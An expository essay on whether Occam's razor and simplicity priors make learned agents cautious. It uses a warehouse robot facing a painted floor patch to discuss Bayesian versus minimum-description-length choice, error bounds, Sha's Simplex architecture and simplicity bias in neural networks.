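# Occam's Razor and Conservative Action in Learned Agents

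## What do simplicity and caution mean for an agent that learns?

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simpler of two explanations that account for the evidence equally well. In *Ockham's Razor*, Sober (2026) presents it as a family of principles that all treat a theory's simplicity as a virtue. Machine learning relies on the idea because more than one rule fits any finite set of data, and a learning program needs some way to choose between them.

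An agent acts conservatively when it stays close to behaviour that people already know to be safe, or when it resorts to a default such as stopping. Designers may want both simplicity and caution in a robot whose mistakes could hurt someone. But a preference for simplicity doesn't by itself make the robot cautious, and in some cases it favours the more dangerous action.

### The parts of a learning agent

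An agent here is a program that acts, observes what happens and acts again. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes agents in very general terms. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well things are going. The agent's history is all the actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every history. A world-model is a hypothesis that predicts the next observation and reward from the history and the current action.

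A policy and a world-model together fix the probability of every possible future, so the agent can calculate what a policy is worth if a given world-model is true. The value of a policy at step t is the reward that the agent expects from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

V = (1 − γ) × E[ r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + … ]

Here E is the expected value, r(t) is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor of at least 0 and below 1. The factor (1 − γ) serves only to keep the result between 0 and 1.

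The agent does not know which world-model is true, so it begins with a prior, a starting probability for each one. After every step, it uses Bayes' rule to multiply each world-model's probability by the probability that world-model gave to what happened, and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The new probabilities are the posterior. If two world-models have made identical predictions so far, the ratio between their probabilities is the same as it was in the prior, however long the history.

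The prior is one form of inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the data equally well. Given the same points, a decision tree fits a step function and linear regression fits a straight line. Every learner needs such a bias, because the cases it has seen imply nothing about new ones without an assumption connecting them. David Hume made this point in 1739. Sober's article in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts Hume's view that all inductive inference presupposes that the future will resemble the past, and that people rely on this assumption out of habit, without rational justification.

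Using simplicity as an inductive bias requires a way to measure it. The usual measure is description length, the number of bits in the shortest program or code that specifies a thing. Short descriptions are scarce, since at most 2^k rules can have a description of k bits or fewer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds this scarcity into its definition by requiring that 2^−length, summed over all rules, be at most 1. A simplicity prior uses these values of 2^−length as starting probabilities, so each extra bit halves a hypothesis's initial share. The most general version is Solomonoff induction, which *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes as Bayesian prediction with this prior over essentially every hypothesis a computer could evaluate.

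A learner can use description lengths in two ways. A minimum description length learner returns the shortest rule that fits the data and discards the rest. A Bayesian learner keeps every hypothesis that fits and averages their predictions, weighted by posterior probability. The two often agree on ordinary cases, but they can disagree sharply on rare cases where a mistake would have serious consequences.

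Description length also depends on the language used. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that switching languages changes all lengths by at most a constant, but that the constant can be arbitrarily large. They add that what makes a language "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem.

### Four things that can be simple

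Suppose a robot carries parcels across a warehouse. It has crossed many times without trouble, always on bare floor. One day a painted patch lies across its route. At least four things about this robot could be simple, and they affect its safety in different ways.

The robot's world-model could be simple. "All floor holds" is about as short as a hypothesis about floors can get, but it claims more than the robot's experience supports. John Stuart Mill thought it pointless to explain an event by A and B together when A suffices. Sober's article calls this a "razor of silence" because it leaves open whether B is true. A "razor of denial" goes further and prefers "A and not B" to "A and B". Suppose A is "bare floor holds" and B is "painted patches give way". "All floor holds" then amounts to A and not B, but the robot's history supports only A and gives no evidence about B. A scientist could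 accept A and leave B open, but the robot has to act, and it can't compare crossing a painted patch with going round it until it has some probability for B.

The reward function could be simple too. "One point for each parcel delivered" is very short, partly because it leaves out any penalty for breaking the robot. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a reward function is usually much more succinct than the policy that earns the reward, which is one reason researchers try to infer what people want from what they do. Their main result is that a preference for short descriptions is not enough to make that inference. Explaining behaviour requires both a reward function and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions, and very different pairs can produce exactly the same actions.

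A worker who always walks round painted patches may want to avoid a fall and plan well, want nothing and follow a fixed route, or want to fall and reliably pick the worst way to do it. Her behaviour fits all three explanations equally well. Each explanation pairs a reward with a way of planning. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some of the absurd pairs are among the shortest descriptions available, and that the pair with the reversed reward is about as short as the sensible one. Their argument is partly informal and assumes a reasonable language for writing the descriptions. If it is right, the learner needs an assumption about what people want or how they plan that it cannot get from observation.

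The policy is a third candidate. "Walk straight ahead" is a short policy. "Find the policy with the highest value under this world-model and this reward function" is also short, though less obviously, because the search adds only a fixed amount of code to the descriptions of the world-model and the reward function. A policy with a short description can therefore produce intricate behaviour, and running the search may take far more computation than any machine has.

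It is also harder to justify a preference for short policies than for short hypotheses. Probabilities sum to 1, so a hypothesis can gain probability only if others lose some, which is why only some hypotheses can have short codes. Values have no such constraint, so the agent can raise its estimate for one policy without lowering the others. A bias towards simple policies therefore needs a separate justification. One possibility is that a complex policy can look good by luck when the agent has estimated its value from a few noisy trials.

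Finally, an agent may have a simple model of a trusted person. In Cohen and Hutter's design, the agent can hand a decision to a mentor, a trusted person or policy that chooses for it. The agent keeps separate probabilities over mentor-models, each a policy the mentor might be following, and updates them only on the steps where the mentor chose. If the robot's mentor is the worker, and the robot has only seen her on bare floor, then "she walks straight ahead" and "she walks straight ahead but goes round painted patches" both fit everything it has seen, and the first is shorter. But she may know that the patches cover open pits and go round them, which the shorter model would not predict.

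Conservative action concerns distance from something safe and has no direct link to description length, so it is not a fifth item on this list. A fallback action is the default that designers assume to be safe, such as stopping, doing nothing or handing over to a person. For the robot, it is a detour over bare floor. The detour takes more bits to describe than a straight line, so the simplest policy and the conservative policy already differ.

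Distance from safe behaviour is ambiguous because it depends on how the behaviour is described. When the robot rolls onto the paint, its motor commands are familiar, but it has never driven on that surface before. Cohen and Hutter consider the strictest rule, which permits only actions that the agent has already seen the mentor take in the same state. They reject it for complex environments, where the same state hardly ever comes up twice. Instead, they want an agent that takes a novel sequence of actions only when it is quite sure that its world-model extends to the new case.

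### The painted floor

Suppose that "all floor holds" takes 10 bits to describe and "all floor holds except painted patches" takes 14, because the exception adds 4 bits. The simplicity prior gives them weights of 2^−10 and 2^−14, a ratio of 16 to 1. Both hypotheses predicted every safe crossing of bare floor with certainty, so the robot's experience doesn't change the ratio. If these are the only two hypotheses, the probability that the patch holds is 16/17, about 94%, and the probability that it gives way is 1/17, about 6%.

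Another thousand safe crossings of bare floor would not lower that 6%, because the hypothesis behind it confines the danger to the untested case. Safe crossings do count against a hypothesis such as "any stretch of floor gives way one time in ten". A hundred of them multiply its weight by 0.9^100, or roughly 1/38,000, which makes it negligible.

Cohen and Hutter use the same construction in general form. For any unprecedented event, meaning one that has not yet happened in the agent's history, some world-model matches the true one until the event occurs and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Until the event, this model's posterior probability stays at a fixed fraction of the true model's. Cohen and colleagues apply the idea to models of a trusted person. A variant that departs from the original only after the event, and takes Δ more bits to describe, keeps at least 2^−Δ of the original's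 weight. In the painted-floor example, Δ is 4 and the fraction is 1/16.

Now let a successful crossing gain 1, a fall cost 100, and the detour be worth 0. The expected value of crossing is

(16/17) × 1 + (1/17) × (−100) = (16 − 100)/17 ≈ −4.9

The robot should take the detour, even though the simplest hypothesis is very probably true and crossing is the right action under that hypothesis.

A robot that used minimum description length, with the same two hypotheses and the same history, would cross. It keeps only the hypothesis "all floor holds", so it would value the crossing at +1 even if the penalty for a fall were a million. Both robots measure simplicity the same way. They act differently because one of them still considers the more complex hypothesis when it chooses.

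The robot can keep that hypothesis and still cross when the penalty for a fall is small enough. If the penalty is 10, the expected value of crossing is (16 − 10)/17, about +0.35, so the robot should cross. The two actions are equally good when the penalty is exactly 16, because the odds of success are 16 to 1 and one fall then cancels the reward from sixteen successes.

The bit counts are assumed, and the answer depends on them. In a language with no short word for "painted", the exception might take 7 bits. The odds would then be 128 to 1 and crossing would be worth (128 − 100)/129, about +0.22, so the robot would cross, even though the floor is the same and the penalty for a fall is still 100. This is a serious weakness in any plan to get caution from a simplicity prior alone, because the prior reflects how easily a language can express a danger, which may have little to do with how likely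 the danger is.

### Caution in belief and caution in choice

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's epistemic version of Occam's razor, if one theory is simpler than another, it is rational, other things being equal, to believe the simpler one. The robot that takes the detour follows this advice about belief, in the sense that it gives "all floor holds" sixteen times the probability of the alternative. Its caution comes from the next step, when it multiplies probabilities by losses.

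Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, distinguish holding a distorted belief from choosing an action because one error is worse than the other. Their simplest case is a gamble with known odds that pays 10,000 dollars with probability 0.01 and costs one dollar otherwise. Anyone who accepts will nearly always lose a dollar, but the bet is worth about 99 dollars on average, so taking it requires no false belief. Likewise, a walker who sees something long and dark on a forest path can think it is probably a stick and still tread carefully, because mistaking a snake for a stick is the worse error. A biased walker would read the evidence as pointing to a snake more strongly than it does.

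In their model, when missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, a person needs less confidence that the danger is real before she acts, however she formed that belief. In their behavioural experiment, people's choices also changed when one mistake was worse than the other, but a prompt designed to trigger a suspected bias towards seeing hidden agents at work had no detectable effect. One prompt in one experiment is weak evidence about human bias in general. Regardless of that result, frequent false alarms don't prove that the beliefs behind them are distorted.

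A robot acts differently depending on whether its designers build caution into its beliefs or into its penalties. Suppose they distrust the 6% estimate and fix the chance of a fall at one half. With a penalty of 100 for falling, the robot detours, as it did before. With a penalty of 10, it values crossing at (1 − 10)/2, or −4.5, and detours again, although on the original odds it should have crossed. The inflated probability affects every decision about painted patches, including those where a fall would hardly matter. If the designers leave the belief alone and set the penalty correctly, the robot detours only where the detour is worth taking.

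The precautionary principle, which permits protective measures before science has fully established a harm, is usually a rule about what to do. But Martin Peterson, in *Should the precautionary principle guide our actions or our beliefs?* (2007), defends it as guidance on what to believe and uses an impossibility theorem to argue against it as a decision rule in medicine. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* lists another version, a procedural requirement that sets the steps to follow before a risky decision. One such requirement would be that the robot ask a person before its first contact with paint, which would not require changing the robot's probabilities.

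Juzaszek (2025), in *Doxastic Precautionary Principle as Political Encroachment*, looks for a middle position, in which high stakes raise how much evidence a belief requires but don't count as evidence. He uses an example from the philosopher Keith DeRose. A man passes his bank on a Friday, sees a long queue, and remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks earlier. If little depends on the deposit, he drives home, satisfied that he knows the bank will be open the next day. If a large cheque will bounce unless he makes the deposit before Monday, he goes in to make sure, though he is no less confident than before.

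The same is true of the robot's 94% confidence that the patch will hold. If the penalty for a fall is 10, crossing is worthwhile only when the robot is more than 10/11 sure, or about 91%, so 94% is enough. If the penalty is 100, the robot must be more than 100/101 sure, or about 99%, and 94% is too low. Whether one describes this as a higher standard for belief or as ordinary arithmetic about action, the robot's confidence stays the same and the confidence required to cross rises with the penalty.

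Occam's razor supplied the odds of 16 to 1, but not the stakes, which depend on how bad a fall would be and whether a safe way round exists. It also didn't guarantee that the robot would have a hypothesis about painted patches. Some designs also choose actions using the worst-case hypothesis instead of averaging over all of them. What must be added to Occam's razor before it leads to caution?

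## Why trust a simpler rule where mistakes are dangerous?

Defenders of Occam's razor disagree about what it provides, and therefore about what it lacks. Most of their arguments concern prediction. They show that preferring short hypotheses keeps total error low or eventually leads to the truth, but neither result rules out a single mistake that destroys the agent, such as a robot's fall. An argument from engineering concerns action directly, but it uses "simple" in a different sense.

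### Short codes are scarce

The argument from coding starts from the facts that probabilities sum to 1 and that only a few hypotheses can have short codes. A learner that assigns its short codes to probable hypotheses will, on average, need fewer bits to record which hypothesis is true.

These limits mean that most hypotheses in an infinite list must start with little probability, but they don't determine which ones. A designer could give the shortest code to "painted patches give way" and still satisfy the limits.

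The no-free-lunch theorems make this objection general. Suppose the warehouse has n untested patches, each of which either holds or gives way. There are then 2^n possible warehouses, and any way of predicting the patches is right half the time on average across all of them. A preference for simplicity can do better only if some warehouses are more likely than others. According to *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), the assumptions that let a learning algorithm succeed in some circumstances make it fail in others.

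### Do policies need a razor of their own?

The coding argument is even weaker for policies, because an agent can assign high values to any number of them, whereas its probabilities must sum to one. A policy written as an enormous table of situations and actions also has exactly the same value as a three-line program that takes the same actions.

One answer is that simple beliefs lead to simple policies. In posterior sampling, an agent draws a single world-model at random from its posterior and follows the best policy for that model. Under a simplicity prior, the drawn model usually has a short description, and describing its best policy takes only c more bits, the fixed number needed to describe the search for that policy.

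On the painted floor, this gives a policy of 10 + c bits for crossing and one of 14 + c bits for the detour. The agent's beliefs already include the 4-bit difference, so a separate penalty on long policies would count it twice. This way of choosing also doesn't make the robot careful, because the robot would draw "all floor holds" 16 times out of 17 and cross, even with a penalty of 100 for a fall.

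Noise gives a better reason to favour simple policies. Suppose the robot tries 100 elaborate routes a few times each. All of them are worth 0, but the robot's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking route will then seem worth about 2.5, and the robot will probably prefer it to a plain route that really is worth 1. Statisticians reduce such mistakes by pulling uncertain estimates towards a baseline, a method called shrinkage.

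Designers who fear falls could choose the detour, rather than the shortest policy, as the baseline to shrink towards. Some of the best-known algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, don't favour short policies. PPO and SAC, for example, can add a bonus for randomness, which encourages a policy to keep trying different actions.

People who work near the robot also benefit from simple policies because they can predict what it will do. If it never enters the loading bay, they can plan around that, and an inspector can check whether it has stayed out. A rule with forty exceptions creates more borderline cases to argue about. This is a good argument for simplicity in rules that people have to rely on, but description length doesn't measure how predictable a rule makes the robot. "Take the action with the highest expected value" is short, but nobody in the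 warehouse could use it to predict what the robot will do next.

### A limit on total prediction error

The best-known theoretical result in favour of a simplicity prior is a limit on how much error a Bayesian predictor can accumulate. The error is log loss, which is −log2 of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome. The loss is 0 bits for an outcome predicted with certainty and 1 bit for an outcome given a probability of one half.

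Let w be the starting weight of some hypothesis in the mixture. Sterkenburg proves that on any sequence of observations

loss of the mixture − loss of the hypothesis ≤ −log2 w

The proof uses the fact that the probability the mixture gives to the whole sequence is a weighted sum over all its hypotheses, so it is at least w times the probability that this one hypothesis gives. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture loses at most −log2 w bits more than the hypothesis does. With a simplicity prior, w is 2^−L for a hypothesis of L bits, so the extra loss is at most L bits, however long the sequence is.

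A fixed lifetime allowance of error does not rule out a dangerous mistake, because the allowance is measured in bits and the robot can use all of it in one step. Suppose the painted patch really does give way, and the hypothesis that it does has a starting weight of 1/17. The allowance is then log2 17, or about 4.1 bits. The robot has lost nothing when it reaches the paint, and it gives a fall a probability of 1/17. If it crosses and falls, it loses log2 17 bits, which is the whole allowance, so the theorem still holds even though the robot has fallen into a pit.

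The robot could also take the detour every time. Its predictions about the detour are correct, so it incurs no loss, and its 6% estimate for a fall on the other route doesn't change. That estimate could be badly wrong and the theorem would still hold, because the theorem covers only predictions about what the robot observes. An agent choosing between two actions needs a prediction for each, but it tests only the prediction for the action it takes.

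A further difficulty is that changing the language changes the lengths, and so the allowance. Defenders answer that the predictions from different languages converge as data accumulate. A separate problem is that no program can compute the full Solomonoff prior, and the usual answer is to approximate it. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that these two answers conflict, because computable approximations don't always converge.

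The robot's language determines the odds it assigns to the first painted patch, and crossing bare floor never changes those odds, so even perfect convergence would come too late.

Real programs are also limited in what they can learn, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1963. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence that it never learns by computing its prediction at each step and choosing an outcome to which it gave a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. The ideal Solomonoff predictor is exempt from this argument only because no computer can run it.

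Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, objects to using Solomonoff's theory to defend the razor. His slides *Occam's data-compressor* set out the argument he rejects, which is that a preference for simplicity is justified because predictors of a certain type prefer simplicity and are reliable in essentially every case. He replies that their reliability comes from the assumption, already built into these predictors, that the data come from an "effective" process, roughly one that a computer could simulate.

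The mathematics supports him, because a Bayesian mixture converges on the true process whenever that process has positive prior weight, whether or not the prior favours short descriptions. A simplicity prior does give a smaller error bound when the true process has a short description, but that helps only someone who already has reason to expect a short description.

### Reaching the truth in the end

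Some defenders of the razor argue that it is a good way to search through theories, starting from the simplest, without assuming that the world is simple. In *Preferring Simplicity*, Gilboa and Samuelson (2009) give the example of two commuters who check whether a bus runs in six consecutive 12-hour periods. They see 0 1 0 1 0 1, where 1 means it ran. Sally picks the simplest theory, that the bus runs every second period. Lisa treats every theory that fits as equally good and happens to choose the binary digits of 43/128, which match all six observations and predict 1 0 0 0 0 0 for the next six.

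Gilboa and Samuelson turn this into a game in which an agent predicts one outcome after another. An agent that starts with the simplest theory and moves to the next simplest whenever the data refute the current one will reach the true theory after finitely many steps and make no mistakes from then on, provided the true theory is on its list. An agent that judges theories only by fit may never settle on one, and may predict no better than chance. So a preference for simplicity does at least as well as indifference in every environment, and better in some, except in what they call a simplicity trap. In such a trap, the process that produces the data systematically misleads any agent that prefers simple theories. They add that a more cautious version of the preference protects against these traps.

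The agent is scored on its long-run average, so no finite number of mistakes affects its score. A wrong prediction loses it one point, but the game continues, and its predictions don't affect what happens next. A robot that can break is different, because its first serious mistake may end the run and everything that happens afterwards depends on what it did.

The philosopher Kevin Kelly defends the razor as the most efficient route to the truth. He argues that an inquirer who holds the simplest theory compatible with the data will, in the worst case, change her mind fewer times than one who jumps ahead to a complex theory. The effects that the complex theory predicts may not appear until the second inquirer has given it up, and she then has to change her mind again. Kelly's argument, like Gilboa and Samuelson's, doesn't assume that the truth is simple. But he counts changes of mind without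 considering the harm each one may involve, and the robot on the painted floor would have to fall before it gave up "all floor holds."

### A limit on the failure rate

Statistical learning theory gives a guarantee after a finite number of trials, which is closer to what a safety engineer would want. Suppose a rule takes L bits to describe and has come through m independent trials without a failure. With confidence 1 − d, its true failure rate is at most

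(L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / m

Yang and colleagues prove the bound in this form for the shortest rule that fits the data. A rule that fails with probability p passes m independent trials with probability (1 − p)^m, which is at most e^(−pm). But a learner considers many rules, and a bad one could pass by luck. So the proof gives each rule of L bits a share d × 2^−L of the total permitted risk d. The values of 2^−L sum to at most 1, so the shares sum to at most d. Setting e^(−pm) equal to a rule's share and solving for p gives the formula.

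After 10,000 trials without a failure, a 200-bit rule fails at most 1.4% of the time, with 99% confidence. For a 1,000-bit rule the limit is 7.0%. The longer rule isn't necessarily more dangerous, because these are upper limits and its true failure rate could be lower than the shorter rule's. Above roughly 14,400 bits, which is less than two kilobytes, the limit passes 100% and is useless. Related results called PAC-Bayes bounds can give useful limits for much larger policies, and researchers have tried them on robots.

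The limit includes a term for the rule's length because the engineers chose the rule after seeing the trials. If they had fixed one rule beforehand and then run 10,000 clean trials, they could drop that term and get a limit of ln(100)/10,000, or about 0.05%, even for a rule of a billion bits. Where fresh tests are possible, they give a better reason to trust a rule than its simplicity does.

Whether 1.4% is good enough depends on the penalty for a fall. If the penalty is 100, the robot needs a failure rate below 1 in 101, or about 0.99%. The 200-bit rule would need about 14,500 clean trials to guarantee that, and about 143 million to guarantee a failure rate of one in a million.

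*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) defends the razor using guarantees of this kind, again without assuming that the truth is simple. The aim is for a rule's error on past data to indicate its error on new data. If the learner's rules are flexible enough to fit every possible set of labels, some rule will fit whatever happens, so a good fit is no evidence that the rule will do well on new data. If the learner limits that flexibility and has enough data, then with high probability every rule's error on past data is close to its true error. The learner gets this guarantee by trading some fit for simplicity.

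If the available rules are simple and none is any good, people can probably tell from the record before they rely on one. That may be the most useful thing simplicity offers where mistakes are dangerous. Sterkenburg adds that such guarantees apply to the procedure for choosing a rule, before the data arrive. They don't by themselves give the probability that the particular rule it returned is safe.

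All of this assumes that new cases come from the same source as the trials. The robot's 10,000 crossings were all on bare floor, so they give no upper bound on how often painted patches give way. Sterkenburg warns that such a change in conditions can undermine what a learner has learned. Yang and colleagues show how a preference for short rules can cause a learner to fail when conditions change.

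Yang and colleagues' simplest example is a rule that should accept any string of 0s followed by an equal number of 1s. If the training data contain every string of up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A list of those two strings can be shorter than a program that compares the two counts, so a minimum description length learner may return the list. The list classifies all the training data correctly but wrongly rejects 000111. They call such a rule a shortcut.

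They also trained two small language models to evaluate arithmetic expressions. One received all the working so far, while the other received only the part of the problem it was solving. Both were at least 99.6% accurate when the working was no longer than in training. When it was 25% to 50% longer, the first model's accuracy fell to 24.5%, while the second's stayed at 99.3%. This result fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that a preference for short rules caused the drop, because neither model literally searches for the shortest rule.

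The second model succeeded because its designers hid information they knew was irrelevant. The robot's designers can't do the same unless they know which features of a floor matter. If they hid colour from the robot, it would treat painted patches as ordinary floor, which would be a mistake if the paint covered a pit.

### Simple enough to check

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, made a different case for simplicity in his 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. He argued that engineers could use complex programs but should keep a simple one in reserve.

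Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove that a fast one is. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not add, delete or alter any. A small verified program then checks whether the result is in order. If the fast program takes too long or gets the order wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, and would still be correct if a person replaced the fast program.

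A robot's commands are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is the right one. Sha's Simplex architecture instead checks where the command would lead. A complex controller normally runs the machine while a simple, verified controller stands by. A monitor lets each command through unless it might take the machine into a state from which the simple controller could not recover.

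The switch has to happen early. Foo, in slides also titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, compares a late switch to braking just before a wall. To decide when to switch, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a measure of how far the machine is from its target that keeps falling while the simple controller is running. A common choice is V(x) = xᵀPx, where x is the machine's state written as a list of numbers and P is a fixed matrix. The states where V is below a given level form an ellipsoid. If the machine's state is inside the ellipsoid, the simple controller keeps it there and brings the machine to its target. The engineers find the largest such ellipsoid that fits within the machine's physical and safety limits, and the monitor switches controllers when the state reaches its edge.

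Sha measures complexity by the number of states someone has to check rather than by description length. His main example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and sophisticated, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747. Sha calls the older design simple, whatever its length, because engineers had used it for more than 25 years and understood it well. The instruction "Find the policy with the highest value" takes far fewer bits to write than those control laws, but checking what the resulting policy will do in every state could be infeasible.

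A rough formula shows why a simple backup helps. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides based on Sha's, gives the probability that a program runs for a time t without failing as

R = e^(−kCt/E)

where C is its complexity, E is the effort that went into developing it, and k is a constant. Take a program that fails once in ten years on average. It gets through one year with probability 90.5%. If the developers divide the same effort between three versions that vote, each version fails three times as often, and the chance that at least two survive the year is only 83.3%. If they put half the effort into the original and half into a backup with a tenth of its complexity, the chance that at least one survives is 99.6%. These figures assume that the programs fail independently and that the switch between them is perfect. Foo reports that Sha himself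 thought independent failures and perfect checks hard to achieve in practice.

The Simplex architecture suits learned controllers because it doesn't require them to be verified. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies it to systems with deep-learning components, where the backup typically stops the machine or does something equally simple. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes it as a last line of defence for systems too complex to verify completely.

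The backup can restrict what the learned controller does. Foo's slides suggest that this is rarely a problem, because the simple controller can generally recover from more states than the complex one would enter. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a real limit, because the learned controller has only as much freedom as the region that engineers have certified for the backup. Their system therefore switches between several backups to enlarge that region. In their tests, it stayed safe when they introduced faults, and it protected a robot whose main controller had learned by copying recorded behaviour.

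The warehouse robot's backup could be a controller that stops it. If the engineers certify only floor that someone has inspected, the monitor will stop the robot before it reaches the painted patch, even if the learned controller assigns a 99% probability that the patch will hold. But if they calculated the region assuming that all floor holds, the region will include the patch, and the monitor will let the robot drive onto it. Stopping there won't keep the robot out of the pit.

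## Is the simplest behaviour that agents learn also the cautious one?

Engineers design the backup controller in Sha's architecture and check it before use. Many agents instead learn their behaviour, usually with a neural network, a program whose output depends on many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs fit the examples or earn a high reward. Networks often end up with simple behaviour even without a reward for simplicity, and some researchers add one.

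Whether this makes an agent safer depends on what we measure. An agent generalises if it does well on cases it didn't meet in training, and it is robust if it keeps doing well when something disturbs it. Harm is the damage its actions cause, including damage from rare mistakes. A warehouse robot that drives well over new stretches of bare floor, or stays on course with dust on its lens, could still drive onto the painted patch and fall into the pit. Most of the experiments below measured generalisation or robustness, and very few measured harm.

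### The bias before training starts

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, chose a problem small enough that they could measure the bias directly. A Boolean function of seven inputs assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 128 combinations of seven bits, so there are 2^128 such functions, about 3 × 10^38. The researchers set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. No program can compute true description length, so they estimated a function's complexity from how well its list of 128 outputs compressed.

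The network computed a given simple function far more often than a given complex one. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^−K, where K is its complexity in bits, which is the form of the simplicity prior. The exact rate matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. At this rate the two effects cancel, so the network is about equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.8K), functions of 100 bits would together be 2^10, or 1,024, times as probable as functions of 50 bits.

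Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias toward simple functions by drawing the network's starting weights from a wider range. At the widest setting, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but the network computed mostly complex ones because there are so many of them. They then trained a network with the stronger bias and one with the weaker bias on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. The network with the stronger bias made clearly fewer mistakes on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones. A learner that chose at random among all the functions that fitted the 64 examples did no better than guessing.

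Accuracy on new images similarly fell as the range of starting weights widened on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The networks trained on these images were too large for the full calculation, so the argument here rests on their resemblance to the small case.

All of this evidence concerns generalisation to new cases from the same source, but one detail also matters for caution. Across 1,000 random starting points, the function that the strongly biased network reached most often was typically simpler than the target. A function can be simpler than the target because it leaves out an exception. For example, if the exception for paint is true and the learner drops it, "all floor holds" remains. However, the experiment counted every mistake equally, so it doesn't show whether networks tend to drop the exceptions that matter most.

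### Does simplicity explain the success?

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object to explanations that appeal to the simplicity of the particular rule a network learns. Earlier guarantees from learning theory depend on limiting the flexibility of a learner's whole class of rules, a condition modern networks don't meet. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels on training images with random ones, and their networks still fitted the labels almost perfectly. This shows that the networks' class of rules is very flexible, yet the same networks generalise well when the labels are real.

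Many researchers explain this by saying that training finds a simple rule among those that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that this explanation assumes simple rules are more likely to be accurate, and that they know of no theorem connecting an individual rule's simplicity to its accuracy on new cases.

The earlier bound on a rule's failure rate holds for any code that the engineers fix before the trials, even one that gives the shortest descriptions to the most intricate rules, so it is not such a theorem. Sterkenburg and colleagues similarly point out that the classical guarantees still apply to a small class made up entirely of complicated rules.

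Mingard and colleagues also say that structure in the data is part of the explanation, citing the no-free-lunch theorems. Their experiment is good evidence that the bias of these networks suits some common kinds of data, but it doesn't establish whether the bias suits the data that a robot will meet in a warehouse.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for the limits of this bias on more than 20 datasets. They changed the network's activation function, the small formula that each unit applies to its input, because earlier work had identified it as a main source of the bias. For each dataset, they searched for the activation function that gave the best accuracy on new cases. For image classification, the search found functions close to those in common use. For predicting numbers and for some tables of data, the best networks computed more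 complex functions than standard networks do. On 16 datasets of tables, standard networks generally did worse than decision trees, and the new activation functions closed the gap.

Teney and colleagues attribute this to the abrupt changes that some tasks involve. Two similar photographs usually have the same label, but in a table of data, moving from one day of the week to the next can completely change the right answer. The painted floor is like the table because one small feature determines whether the floor holds. A network that favours smooth functions may do well on almost all of the floor and still be poorly suited to learning about the paint.

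### How much data it takes to give up a shortcut

A preference for simple rules causes the most trouble when a simple rule works in training for the wrong reason. An image classifier may learn to recognise water birds by the water behind them, for instance, and then fail on a duck in a field. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a formula for when a learner should abandon such a shortcut. It uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

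KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log2( p(x)/q(x) )

This is the average number of extra bits needed to record outcomes that follow p with a code designed for q. In their idealised account, the learner chooses the rule with the smallest total of

L + N × D

Here L is the description length of the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average KL divergence between the true answers and the rule's predictions. The learner minimises a total that counts L once and D once for each example, so it selects longer and more accurate rules as the data grow.

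Suppose the background rule takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per example, while a rule based on the bird's shape takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.1. The shape rule takes 900 more bits to describe but saves 0.2 bits per example, so the totals are equal at 4,500 examples. With fewer examples, the learner relies on the background.

More data can also make the learner do worse at new locations. Suppose a third rule works out where someone took each photograph and uses everything known about that place. It takes 5,000 bits and wastes nothing in training, but it fails at a new location. The learner switches to it at 40,000 examples, when the 0.1 bits per example wasted by the bird-shape rule add up to the 4,000 extra bits the third rule takes (4,000 = 0.1 × N). Between 4,500 and 40,000 examples, the learner uses the bird's shape, and the preference for simplicity protects it from the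 third rule.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on pictures of digits, where the network had to decide whether a digit was below or above 5. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue. Small watermarks were a reliable clue in training, but using them took a lot of memorising. As the amount of data changed, the networks changed which clue they used, as the formula predicts. This again tested generalisation, this time to a different mixture of conditions.

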